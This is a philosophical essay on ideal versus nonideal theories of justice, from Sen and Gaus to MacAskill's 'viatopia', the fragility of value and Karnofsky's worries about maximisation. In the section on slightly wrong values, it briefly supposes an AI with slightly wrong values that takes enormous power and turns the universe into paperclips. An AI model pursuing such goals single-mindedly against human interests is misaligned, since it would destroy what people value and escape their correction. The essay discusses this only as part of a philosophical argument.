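In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen argued that a picture of the perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing between real policies. To show that it isn't necessary, he compared justice with height. People can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley by measuring both, without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world. In the same way, they can see that abolishing slavery makes a society more just before they have decided what perfect justice would be.

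A picture of the ideal society isn't enough to rank real societies, because they fall short of it in different ways. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, explains that one society may lack liberty and another equality or security, and a description of the ideal doesn't tell us how to weigh these failings against each other. We also can't simply choose the society that most resembles the ideal. Sen pointed out that a person who likes red wine best may still prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red.

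Robeyns (2010), in *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, agrees that a picture of the perfect society isn't sufficient but thinks reformers often need one. She imagines two welfare states. One has low taxes and many people in insecure, badly paid jobs. The other has higher taxes and fewer working poor, but more people who are unemployed for years. She says people appeal to ideal principles, such as equality of opportunity, to decide which is more just. They do, but it's hard to see how a picture of the perfect society would help, since it would presumably contain neither working poverty nor long-term unemployment and so wouldn't show which is worse.

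Robeyns also considers citizens who believe their society already treats men and women with complete justice. She thinks a critic can answer them only by saying what full gender justice requires. But the critic could show that the society isn't completely just by pointing to one possible change that would make it more so. The critic would need the full account only to confirm that nothing was left to do.

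### Simmons and the path to the summit

A. John Simmons gave a stronger reply to Sen in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He thinks the purpose of reform is to reach perfect justice eventually, so a reformer comparing two lesser peaks has to know which one is on a workable route to the summit, as well as which is higher. She can't identify that route without saying where the summit is.

In an example from Robeyns, a society scores 50 for justice on a scale where 100 is perfect. It can move to B, which scores 70, or to S, which scores 55. From B it can later reach at most 80, but from S it can reach 95, and it can't switch between the two routes. Anyone comparing only the next step would choose B and lose the chance of reaching 95.

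This shows that reformers should look more than one step ahead, but not that they need an ideal, because every comparison in the example is between imperfect societies. Someone who didn't know what a society scoring 100 would look like could still choose S if she knew what came after it and was fairly sure of getting there. If B reliably leads to 80, and a failed attempt from S leaves the society at 55, then S has the higher expected final score only if the attempt has more than a five in eight chance of success.

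Chappell's test of direction has a similar limit, since he concedes that it is sometimes worth crossing a local minimum, where things get worse before they get better. A directional account can allow for this if it covers sequences of changes as well as single ones.

In a comment on Robeyns's essay, the economist John Quiggin suggested that visionary goals can also motivate people to work for small improvements. That seems plausible, though a goal can motivate people without accurately describing the best possible society.

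### Why there is more than one peak

Gerald Gaus tried to work out when Simmons would be right. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), he pictured possible societies as a landscape. Height represents how just a society is, and the horizontal distance between two societies represents how much their institutions differ. If the landscape has a single peak, like Mount Fuji, reformers can reach the top by continuing to climb, even if they don't know where it is. They need to know where the highest peak is only if there are several, because they could then climb a lower one by mistake.

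Whether there are several peaks depends on how institutions affect one another. Suppose a society has four areas of policy and can run each by market, bureaucracy or democratic vote, which gives 81 possible arrangements. If the areas didn't interact, there would be only one peak, because each area would have a best institution whatever happened in the other three, and reformers could reach that peak by improving one area at a time.

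Suppose the areas interact so strongly that we can't predict how just the result of changing one of them will be. Each arrangement has eight neighbours, because any of the four areas could switch to either of two other institutions. If the scores are unrelated and there are no ties, each arrangement has a one in nine chance of being a peak, meaning that it is better than all its neighbours. On average, nine of the 81 arrangements will be peaks, and someone who changes one area at a time and accepts only improvements could get stuck at eight of them without reaching the best arrangement. With ten areas, there are 59,049 arrangements and, on average, about 2,800 peaks.

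Gaus borrowed this way of thinking from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who studied how a gene's effect on an organism depends on the organism's other genes. An ideal is of little use in a landscape as jagged as the one just described, because even a slight error about a society's institutions could lead to a large error about how just it is. As Wiens explains, Simmons is right only about intermediate landscapes, which have several peaks but are smooth enough that nearby societies are usually similar in justice.

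### The Choice

In a reply to his critics, Gaus illustrates the problem by describing a socialist who wants people to vote on public goods, incomes and the distribution of jobs, and to leave ordinary goods to the market. At present, officials decide on public goods and the market determines everything else.

| Society | Public goods | Ordinary goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
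| Present | Officials | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| One step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| One step away from it | Officials | Market | Officials | Market | 60 |
| Both reforms together | Vote | Market | Officials | Market | Unknown |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Voting on public goods brings the society's institutions closer to the ideal. But if incomes remain very unequal, the wealthy may control the vote more than they controlled the officials, so the justice score falls to 40. Letting officials set incomes reduces inequality and raises the score to 60, but the socialist counts this as a move away from her ideal because it gives power to an expert elite instead of citizens.

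She now faces what Gaus calls "The Choice". She can take an improvement she is fairly sure of, or give it up to pursue an ideal she is much less sure of. He argues that theorists are almost bound to face this choice as institutions become more numerous and more connected. An ideal theorist needn't choose the ideal every time, but if she never did, her ideal would give her little guidance.

Suppose that after stepping down to 40, the society either reaches 100 or gets stuck. Aiming for the ideal then has a higher expected final score than settling for 60 if the chance of success is above one in three. But the socialist may also be wrong about how good the ideal is. If it is equally likely to be worth 50 or 100, its average value is 75, and the chance of reaching it has to be above four in seven.

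Losses along the way also matter. If the society spends twenty years at 40 when it could have been at 60, it then needs ten years at 100 instead of 60 to make up the loss. Many who lived through those twenty years would not be alive to benefit.

Gaus doubts that anyone could supply these probabilities. People can predict fairly well what happens when a society changes one institution, because they have seen similar societies. They know much less about a society in which many unfamiliar institutions interact. He expects that if the socialist ever got close to her ideal, she would see it differently and probably revise it.

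This uncertainty greatly weakens the case for aiming at the ideal, but it doesn't prove that settling for 60 is better. If any estimate of the chance of success between 10% and 90% is reasonable, the two options can't be ranked. The case for the nearby improvement then needs another premise, perhaps that people shouldn't impose a loss on others for a gain they can't justify expecting. That premise seems right when the loss is large and falls on people who never agreed to it.

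Gaus thinks some people should look beyond the nearest improvements. He compares society to a manufacturer who assigns most of her research teams to small changes to an existing product and a few to radical alternatives. He also thinks that people with other ideals can notice good options that the socialist has overlooked. But the more varied a society's views are, the less likely its members are to agree on one ideal, so a society diverse enough to find the ideal would never pursue it together. In response, he proposes what he calls the Open Society, in which people with different ideals share some basic rules and keep learning from one another.

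### Objections to Gaus

Critics have asked whether people really face The Choice. Räikkä (2017), in *Gaus on Ideal Justice*, argues that they can usually pursue both aims. In his example, a head teacher sets up one committee to find out how to end bullying and another to deal with bullying in the meantime. She runs out of money before either committee finishes, but he thinks such conflicts are usually fairly easy to resolve.

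Gaus's figures partly support Räikkä. The step up to 60 changes who sets incomes, and the step down to 40 changes who decides on public goods, so nothing in the example prevents the society from making both. It could move to 60 first and introduce the vote later, when incomes were more equal. Gaus notices that someone with a different sense of which societies are similar would see the step to 60 as progress towards the ideal. The socialist has to choose only if letting officials set incomes makes later reform harder, for example because they refuse to give up their power. So a reformer needs to know how easy each step is to reverse, which the justice scores don't measure.

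Neufeld and Watson, in *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*, complain that Gaus gives few concrete cases apart from twentieth-century communist movements. They want an example in which a follower of John Rawls had to give up a large nearby gain to get closer to the just society Rawls described. Followers of Rawls propose reforms that other citizens can accept, and to defend a reform they have to describe how society would look with it in place. They may build up a picture of a fully just society this way without ever sacrificing other people's interests to reach it.

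Gaus replies that institutions that can coexist may still interact badly. He cites fieldwork by the political economists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, which found that real institutions are bundles of rules that depend heavily on one another. This finding supports his claim that the landscape is rugged, but it isn't the example his critics asked for.

Neufeld and Watson also argue that a picture of the destination can help even when a society could get there through a series of improvements. Suppose a society could move toward either a utilitarian ideal or a Rawlsian one in this way. Some reforms would bring it closer to both, but eventually the two ideals would require different reforms, and people may want at least a sketch of each before they choose. Similarly, Hana and Joel can fund bed nets together without describing their ideal worlds, but if they were founding a charity to last a hundred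 years, each would want to know what the other hoped it would eventually achieve.

Stone (2020), in *Ideal Theory*, objects more broadly that Gaus's model doesn't match any contemporary theory of justice. Gaus assumes that an ideal theorist judges societies both by how just they are and by how close their institutions are to the ideal. Stone thinks even libertarians, who seem the most likely to fit the model, use only the distance from their ideal state. Gaus had already said that he was describing only one interesting class of ideal theories. But if hardly any theories belong to that class, his argument is mainly a warning about a mistake people could make.

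Wiens worries instead that Gaus says little about how anyone justifies a society's justice score. Gaus begins with a score for every society and asks how to reach the high ones. Wiens thinks philosophers justify an ideal by making some assumptions about how people behave, comparing the societies that fit those assumptions, and picking the best. Gaus seems to defend the Open Society in much the same way. If so, he has an ideal of his own, which could distract people from greater justice just as he says other ideals do.

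Gaus answers that he left the scores unexplained on purpose, so that his argument would apply whatever theory of justice a person held. He also thinks Wiens defines "ideal" too broadly, because anyone who picks the best item from a list would have one. Plato and Thomas More instead imagined a fully just society and held it up as an inspiration, without ranking all the alternatives. The distinction is fair, but Wiens is still right that Gaus recommends one kind of society over others. Gaus himself accepts that the Open Society has to exclude people who insist on living only by the rules they think best.

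David Estlund defends theorising about full justice even if it never guides a reform. In *Just and Juster* (2016), he accepts for the sake of argument that people need only comparisons to make choices. But they need to know how much more just one outcome is than another, as well as which is more just. Suppose a campaigner could work either on closing a loophole that lets judges take gifts or on another cause where she is sure to succeed. If closing the loophole would improve justice twice as much, she should choose it only if her chance of success is at least a half. She couldn't work this out from a ranking of outcomes from less to more just.

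Estlund then asks where the comparisons come from. People are surer that slavery is unjust than they are of many comparisons between societies, and "slavery is unjust" classifies slavery as unjust without comparing it to anything. A theorist who works only with "more just" and "less just" ignores some of the best evidence available. This is a good reason for a directional account to use such convictions, but it doesn't show that reformers need a detailed picture of the perfect society, because nobody needs one to condemn slavery.

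Estlund also denies that a theory of justice must be useful to be true. Gaus disagrees, saying in a passage Räikkä quotes that "to think about justice is to think about where we should move". They are partly answering different questions. A philosopher may want to know what perfect justice is whether or not it's achievable, much as a mathematician may study a problem with no application. But knowing that an ideal might be true doesn't help a reformer decide what to do next.

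### Utopianism, piecemeal engineering and viatopia

Karl Popper argued against using an ideal to guide reform long before Sen did. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he described a utopian engineer who draws up a blueprint for a whole society and judges every reform by whether it brings the blueprint closer. Popper preferred piecemeal engineering, which means looking for and fighting society's most urgent evils. A piecemeal engineer may still use blueprints, but for single institutions such as health insurance or arbitration courts.

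Popper thought that people agree more easily about which kinds of suffering to end than about what an ideal life would be. He also thought that reformers can learn from their mistakes only if they can see what went wrong and put it right. Someone who rebuilds a whole society at once can't tell which of a hundred changes caused a problem. They also need a strong central government to carry out the plan, and such governments tend to silence the people who could tell them it is failing. These arguments fit well with Gaus's later ones. Gaus took the name "Open Society" from Popper, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank.

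In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, William MacAskill (2026) proposes a third policy. He considers what people should aim at as companies race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every area. He rejects utopianism because people in every generation have been sure they knew what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants have found the results appalling. But he also thinks fixing one urgent problem at a time is not enough when many huge problems arrive at once. That approach gives people no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

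He suggests aiming for "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open. Travellers lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around before deciding where to go.

| | Utopianism | Piecemeal engineering | Viatopia |
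|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A particular ideal society | An end to the worst present evils | A society from which many good futures stay reachable |
| What people have to know | What the ideal is and how it would work | Which evils are worst and what would reduce them | What helps a society reach good futures of many kinds |
| Reason to accept a loss now | It brings the ideal closer | It prevents a worse evil | It keeps better futures within reach |
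| Main danger | The ideal is wrong | Each repair makes a larger reform harder | People disagree about which futures are good |

Popper allowed a piecemeal engineer to have an ideal and to hope that humanity would reach it one day, whereas MacAskill describes the piecemeal approach as acting without any larger view of where society should go. Popper also valued reforms that people could correct, so he would have had his own reason to avoid a quick fix that nobody could undo. The two policies therefore agree more often than MacAskill suggests. A reader called Simon asked MacAskill for examples of where they would differ, since someone who solves problems one at a time would probably also want wealth, knowledge and peace.

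Piecemeal engineers and viatopians differ when relieving a present evil would remove future options. Suppose a government could cure a common disease ten years sooner by giving a single company control over all advanced AI. A piecemeal engineer who looked only at the disease might accept, while a viatopian would ask whether the country could ever take that power back. Popper would probably have asked this too, so the example is mainly an objection to a short-sighted version of his policy.

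MacAskill also defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged today by a highly intelligent and well-informed observer. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with an even chance of reaching it and an even chance of a future worth nothing is a viatopia, while a society certain to get a future worth 45 is not. If "worth nothing" means extinction, many people would be surprised to hear that the first society was in a good position.

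Applying the definition also requires an estimate of how good the best futures would be, and a scale with a zero point, without which it makes no sense to say that one future is half as good as another. MacAskill therefore avoids naming a destination, but his definition still requires judging how valuable the possible destinations are. He offers a looser definition for people who reject such a scale, under which a viatopia has a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

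### How neutral the list of goods is

To describe a viatopia, MacAskill adapts Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want. He suggests that some things would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. His provisional list has material abundance, scientific and technological ability, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that a society would be better able to steer if it kept a wide variety of futures possible, encouraged people to reflect on their values, helped better arguments win, and was stable enough to protect these arrangements.

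The list is less neutral than it looks. When Rawls says that people want wealth whatever their aims, he means that each person wants it for her own, but a society's wealth also serves the aims of everyone else in it. If richer people eat more factory-farmed meat, greater abundance could make the world worse by Hana's values, even though it helps most people get what they want. She would then have good reason to ask that people treat animals better before she supported growth, while Joel, who cares less about animals, would see no reason to wait.

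Keeping many futures possible isn't neutral either. Someone certain that one religion is true may not want her society to preserve the option of abandoning it. MacAskill can reply that she should doubt herself, because so many people have been certain and wrong. That is a reasonable argument, but to accept it she has to change her mind about religion or about how sure she is.

The goods on the list can also conflict. New technology may bring abundance but also raise the risk of catastrophe. People face this conflict when deciding whether to speed up AI or slow it down, the question MacAskill thought piecemeal reform couldn't settle. They can't use the list to decide unless they also agree on how much abundance to give up for how much safety. They may agree about some cases without fixing exact weights, as the city councillors did, but they will still have to rule some weights out.

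David Mathers, a reader of the essay, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The comparison with a teenager's education is a partial answer. People know what tends to help teenagers because they have seen many of them grow up, but nobody has seen a society go through a change as large as the one MacAskill expects. The evidence is stronger for some items on the list than for others. History gives us strong reasons to avoid war, but we know much less about how to arrange public debate so that better arguments win.

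Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He also doubted that most people have the ability, or a good enough philosophical tradition, to reflect well on their values, and he expected AI to make this worse or at least not help enough. He thought only a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough for everyone to accept, would solve the problem. That requirement may be stricter than necessary. People can agree that bribery and censorship make a debate worse without agreeing on what a perfect debate would be, just as in Sen's example of the mountains. Wei Dai's objection is harder to answer if a society has to decide when it has reflected enough to act on the result.

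Tristan Katz thought the whole framing was wrong. He argued that if the transition to superintelligence is as dangerous as MacAskill believes, the priority should be to delay it, and an attractive vision of what comes afterwards might give people the wrong idea. Jonas Hallgren replied that delay may not be possible and that people often respond better to a positive goal than to a warning. Viatopia doesn't settle this dispute, since its list includes low risk, which someone could use to defend a delay.

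Mathers also noticed that MacAskill hadn't mentioned the concentration of wealth or power. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill strongly favours spreading power out, because any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views and has nobody of equal standing to challenge them. He compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which he thinks locked in a way of making decisions and left room to experiment with the results. The convention also shows how hard neutrality is to achieve, since its constitution protected slavery and enslaved people had no part in the debate.

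Argument might not be what produces agreement on such a list. Charbel Raphael, who likes viatopia as a shared goal, points out that shared values usually emerge from history rather than design. He thinks the United Nations Charter shows that countries can still agree on a common direction without becoming alike. He would combine viatopia with local experiments and a separate budget for urgent problems, much as Gaus's manufacturer divides her research teams.

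The rarer the best futures are, the more a society would lose by following only a broad direction. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) reports MacAskill's view that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target. If MacAskill is right, people could have every good on his list, get along well for centuries and still miss most of what they might have achieved.

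## Why similar values disagree more as they are pushed further

If the best futures are as rare as MacAskill believes, two people with slightly different values may hope for different ones. Hana and Joel agree that fewer children should die of malaria, but Joel might still dread the world Hana would build with unlimited power. Simple geometry shows how people who agree on the next step can disagree about where to stop.

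### Two arrows

We can picture every outcome as a point on a sheet of paper, with the present world in the middle. Hana's values are an arrow starting from the present world, and an outcome is better by her values the further it lies in the arrow's direction. Joel's arrow starts at the same point, at an angle of 60 degrees to hers. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the angle between two people's values.

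Hana and Joel each welcome any small change within 90 degrees of their own arrow. Their ranges overlap by 120 degrees, so a third of all small changes please both of them, a third displease both, and a third please only one. If their arrows were only 10 degrees apart, they would disagree about fewer than 6% of small changes.

Now suppose resources are limited, so every outcome must lie within a circle of radius 1 around the present world. Each person's best outcome is the point where their arrow meets the circle.

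| Outcome | Value to Hana | Value to Joel |
|---|---|---|
| Present world | 0 | 0 |
| Hana's best point | 1 | 0.5 |
| Halfway along the circle between the two | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Joel's best point | 0.5 | 1 |

Hana and Joel can move a long way from the centre together. But once they reach the arc of the circle between their best points, any change that would please both would take them outside the circle. That arc is their Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where serving one person's values better means serving someone else's worse. Once there, they can only bargain over which point on the arc to choose.

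With a hundred times the resources, Joel would lose 50 units instead of half a unit when Hana got her way, but he would still get half of what he could have had. The generous compromise at the halfway point also depends on the circle's shape. If the only options lay on a straight line between the two best points, the halfway point would give each of them 0.75, the same as they could expect from tossing a coin to decide who gets their way. So the picture shows why Joel and Hana eventually stop agreeing, but it gives Joel no reason to think Hana's ideal world would be worthless.

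### Why related measures come apart at the extremes

The best tennis players have fast serves, but the fastest serves belong to other good players. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) explains why this pattern is common. If two measures are imperfectly correlated, something else must affect at least one of them. In Lewis's simplified example, wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which matter equally and are unrelated to each other.

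For every ten people whose intelligence is four standard deviations above average, there are about 500 at three. (A standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of people are within one of the average.) The most conscientious of the ten will probably be about 1.5 above average in conscientiousness, for a combined score of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above, for a score of 6. If wealth depends equally on both traits, the richest person is therefore likely to be very clever, but not one of the cleverest.

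The same thing happens with outcomes. If possible outcomes spread out evenly in every direction, the correlation between Hana's scores and Joel's is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 0.5. An outcome four standard deviations above average for her is, on average, two standard deviations above average for him. (Lewis gives these figures for an "R-squared" of 0.5, but 0.5 is the correlation, so R-squared is 0.25.) If the scores also follow a bell curve, Hana and Joel agree less about which outcomes are exceptional as the threshold for "exceptional" rises.

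| Outcomes Hana ranks in her | Share that Joel ranks equally high |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 32% |
| Top 1% | 13% |
| Top 0.01% | 2% |

Liu (2025) explains in *Why Gaussian Copulas Look Dense at Corners but Have Zero Tail Dependence* that the share for such measures eventually falls to zero, but outcomes that are extreme on both measures remain more common than chance would predict. In the last row, the share is 2%, over two hundred times the 0.01% that chance alone would give. Joel will rarely find Hana's favourite outcome among his own favourites, but he can expect to like it much better than an average one. Lewis similarly concludes that the charity that looks best probably isn't the best, but is still the best bet because nobody knows which of the others is better.

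Moral theories may diverge more sharply than this. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who points out that people formed all of these theories around the same ordinary cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by moral rules agree that one should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Alexander compares the theories to train lines that share track through the city and then end on opposite sides of the map. He suggests that utilitarianism, taken to an extreme, would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have everyone singing hymns inside enormous jewelled cubes.

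The fastest server in the world is still a very good tennis player, but a believer wouldn't consider the rats nearly as good as the hymns. Two people who agree about charity and theft will probably agree about similar cases, but this is weak evidence that they will agree about worlds unlike any they have considered. Alexander's extreme examples are jokes, though, and few thoughtful utilitarians want the rats. The examples show that two theories can fit the same ordinary judgements and still disagree sharply about extreme cases, but not how often people's considered values do.

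### If slightly wrong values are disastrous

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argues that human value is "fragile" because leaving out a single value could destroy nearly all the worth of the future. In his examples, a mind with almost all human values except the dislike of boredom might, given enough power, replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that cared about everything except contact with reality might put everyone in machines that simulate a happy life.

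Carlsmith reconstructs the general argument behind this, which draws on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it:

1. Within a familiar range of outcomes, slightly wrong values and the right ones give similar rankings.
2. Someone with enormous power searches a much larger range, where the two rankings stop matching.
3. The best outcome by the wrong values is then, by the right ones, probably no better than an outcome chosen at random.
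4. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. If the correlation between Hana's and Joel's scores stayed at 0.5 however far she went, her ideal would still be fairly good for him. He gets nothing from it only if the correlation disappears.

Agreement can disappear if one person leaves out something the other considers essential. Suppose a society has ten points to divide between happiness and variety. Hana cares only about happiness, while Joel multiplies the two scores. The society starts with two points for each and six unallocated, which Joel values at 4. Hana adds all six to happiness, one at a time. Joel approves of every step, and his total rises to 16. She then moves the two points for variety to happiness as well, and his total falls to 9 and then to 0. Joel would have chosen five points for each, for a total of 25.

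Carlsmith asks why this argument should apply only to AI. Some of his friends would welcome endless repetition of the best experience, or happy lives inside machines. If leaving out boredom or contact with reality destroys all value, then Yudkowsky should regard these friends much as he regards an AI that turns the universe into paperclips. Classical and negative utilitarians have even more in common, and write for the same blogs. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would create as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

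Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the strong and convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they thought about their values for long enough. Yudkowsky expects an AI's values to drift because the world corrects false beliefs but not goals, and the same would be true of humans. Many people also want things mainly for themselves and their families, and two perfectly selfish people can agree on everything except whose pleasure matters. Taken far enough, the argument implies that people should distrust their own future selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly.

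Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maker would, and that one can question the premises in many ways. He also warns against judging people by what would happen if each had absolute power.

Katja Grace, a researcher he cites, replies to Yudkowsky that his examples all change human values in quite specific ways. The society with ten points supports her. Hana's values left out variety altogether, and her choice was worth nothing to Joel. But if she had valued both and cared somewhat more about happiness, she might have chosen six points for happiness and four for variety. That would be worth 24 to Joel, or 96% of the most he could get. Whether slightly different values lead to very different outcomes depends on how they differ, since a wrong weight can do much less damage than a missing value.

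Carlsmith has since raised more doubts. Fragility and convergence are separate questions, because people might end up with slightly different values after long reflection and still like one another's ideal worlds. Powerful agents also might not pursue any goal so single-mindedly. Someone who could get 99% of what she wanted from a small share of the world's resources would have little reason to fight for the rest. But Carlsmith doesn't think that spreading power among many agents would obviously help a person whose values got no share of that power.

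### How far most futures fall short of the best

In the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how much a society would lose if it never aimed precisely at the best future. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. They measure value by gambles, so a future falls below half if a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better.

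Their test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Most people would probably choose this over a coin toss between something better and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that judgement intuitive but conclude that it is probably mistaken.

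They argue, in part, that such a society could still go wrong without its members noticing. It might be far too small, since a galaxy of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a solar system of them. It might treat conscious digital beings as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappeared. It might settle other star systems, which could be its greatest achievement or, in the view of some environmentalists, a catastrophe.

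Theories of well-being show the same pattern as Hana and Joel. Well-being might be only pleasant experience, it might also include knowledge and friendship, or it might be getting what one wants. On all three views, the way to increase it at present is to give people money, education and health care. A society with more advanced technology might be able to fill the universe with "happiness machines" that felt constant bliss but knew nothing and loved nobody. Such a universe could be close to perfect if only pleasant experience matters, but it might lack nearly everything of value if knowledge and friendship matter too.

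Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may work like a product of many factors, so that a low score on any one makes the total low. In their simple model, five independent factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. They treat a future at the 99.9th percentile, worth about 0.48, as the best feasible one, so only about 1.5% of futures would be worth at least half as much as that.

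The result depends heavily on the number of factors and on the assumption that they are independent. If societies that reason well about one moral question also tend to reason well about others, good futures will be more common. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures worse than nothing, which are easy to imagine. Allowing negative factors would not be enough to fix this, because two of them would multiply to give a positive value. The model shows how a single flaw could ruin an otherwise good world, but it is weak evidence about how often that would happen.

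### Bounded and unbounded value

Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask how value grows as a civilisation gains resources. Value can grow for ever on an unbounded view, but on a bounded view it can approach but never exceed a maximum.

If value grows in proportion to resources, a mostly great future requires using most of the resources humanity could ever reach. An ideal civilisation confined to our galaxy would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A mostly great future also requires using those resources in almost exactly the right way, because the best uses are probably far better than ordinary ones.

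An upper limit on value makes a very good future easier to reach only if it applies to the good that humanity itself can add, and even then the effect depends on the details. With that kind of limit, a society might get near the maximum and stop worrying about the rest. If the limit instead applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably so small that total value still grows almost in proportion to it.

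Suppose x units of good are worth x/(x + 1), so ten units are worth 10/11 and no quantity is worth more than 1. Similarly, x units of bad are worth −x/(x + 1). Compare a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and no bad.

| Method | Ten good, one bad | Five good, none bad |
|---|---|---|
| Value good and bad separately, then add | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 0.83 |
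| Subtract the bad first, then find the value | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.83 |

With the first method, a little badness cancels a lot of value. Suppose one star system of happy people is enough to reach half the maximum value. One star system of misery then cancels at least half of the best possible value, even if the other 10,000 billion billion reachable stars are full of joy.

The second method makes mostly great futures much easier to reach, but it has an odd result. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by galaxies of joy, for a total value of zero, adding a single pleasant star system would make this a mostly great future. If badness also has no lower limit, the method may imply that extinction is preferable, because even a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a superb one.

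Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are "fussy" about what counts as mostly great. They make a good case that an upper limit on value alone won't avoid this. But someone who is more certain that the common-sense utopia beats the coin toss than she is of any of these formulas can treat a formula's contrary ranking as evidence against it. Their argument also covers only views that rank every pair of prospects. Hana could hold a directional account on which the common-sense utopia is an enormous improvement but neither better nor worse than the coin toss. On that account, the utopia would not fall short of the best future by any exact fraction.

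A future that achieves only a small fraction of what is possible needn't be empty or miserable either. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that even our own world without any pain might achieve only a tiny part of what is possible. A small target can also be likely to be hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but people fly every day because engineers aim for the shapes that work. People might reach a near-best future if they came to agree on what it was, or if those who disagreed made good enough trades.

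### Whether valuing variety makes the best future easier to reach

MacAskill has since proposed a different kind of bounded view. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on his work with Christian Tarsney, starts from the concern that if technology could copy minds exactly, most standard theories would favour endless copies of whichever life produced the most well-being for the resources it used. MacAskill thinks a world of many different excellent lives would be better.

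On his view, there is a large range of possible kinds of experience. Each experience adds value to its own region of that range, and near-copies add less and less as the region fills up. Up to some very large number of copies, the total value grows almost in proportion to well-being, so the view would not change the case for bed nets. Because the value each region can add is limited, the value of the whole is bounded.

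MacAskill intends his nine-square example only to illustrate the method, so it does not show that a mostly great future is easier to reach. In the example, each square can contribute up to 1, and an experience also adds value to neighbouring squares. Endless copies of a single experience could therefore get close to 6 out of 9, which would count as mostly great. In the full theory, however, any one experience affects a tiny part of the range, so a realistic grid would need trillions of trillions of squares.

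In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill therefore concludes that the target is still very narrow. A future with a wide variety of joyful, human-like lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would lack the inhuman forms that good lives could take. This conclusion depends on his assumption that each experience covers very little of the range, which he supports mainly by intuition. Someone who thought human lives already covered much of the range that matters could accept the rest of the view and expect good futures to be common.

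The view does change which mistakes destroy the most value. A small amount of misery would affect only a small region and leave most of a good future's value intact. But MacAskill's preferred version has what he calls a "cheap suffering" problem. Once a world contains enough suffering of one kind, adding more of it hardly makes things worse, so one barely happy life could justify a vast amount of extra misery. He regards such problems as the strongest argument against the view.

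He also thinks people with different aims could produce variety together. If everyone independently chose the same ideal life, the world would become monotonous, so people who value variety would have a reason to let different groups live differently. Joel's projects might then have some value to Hana partly because she would never have chosen them. But she could still object to any project that caused suffering, however original.

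### Maximising an uncertain target

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, applies a similar worry to effective altruism. He argues that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless one is sure it is the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximise the good, but they disagree about what it is and can't reliably define or measure it. Karnofsky, a funder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had previously thought that the movement's core ideas were solid and that critics should focus on the community.

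Some of its members think the long-run future is better the more people it contains, and others think almost the opposite. In practice, they look for common ground, but he says that if both sides followed their ideas without limits, each would have reason to treat the other as an opponent.

People would also be less honest. Utilitarians disagree about whether their theory justifies breaking an inconvenient promise or exaggerating to win a donation. Karnofsky supposes that 80% of them decide it requires honesty and 20% decide it doesn't. If that 20% deceived people, the community would have unusually low standards of honesty. The honest majority might then reconsider, because honesty works better where it is common. He also expects that people who derived every action from a single goal would often be bad friends, since helping a friend in need is usually inconvenient.

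Karnofsky doesn't think the community looks like this. He credits its members' moderation and mixed values rather than its principles, and he worries that the principles won't restrain people as the movement grows. A reader replied that most of the pressure is against maximising, because people want to be liked, to live normal lives and to avoid seeming strange, so a movement's members may need reminding why maximising matters. Neither offers measurements, so we can't tell from their exchange which pressure is stronger.

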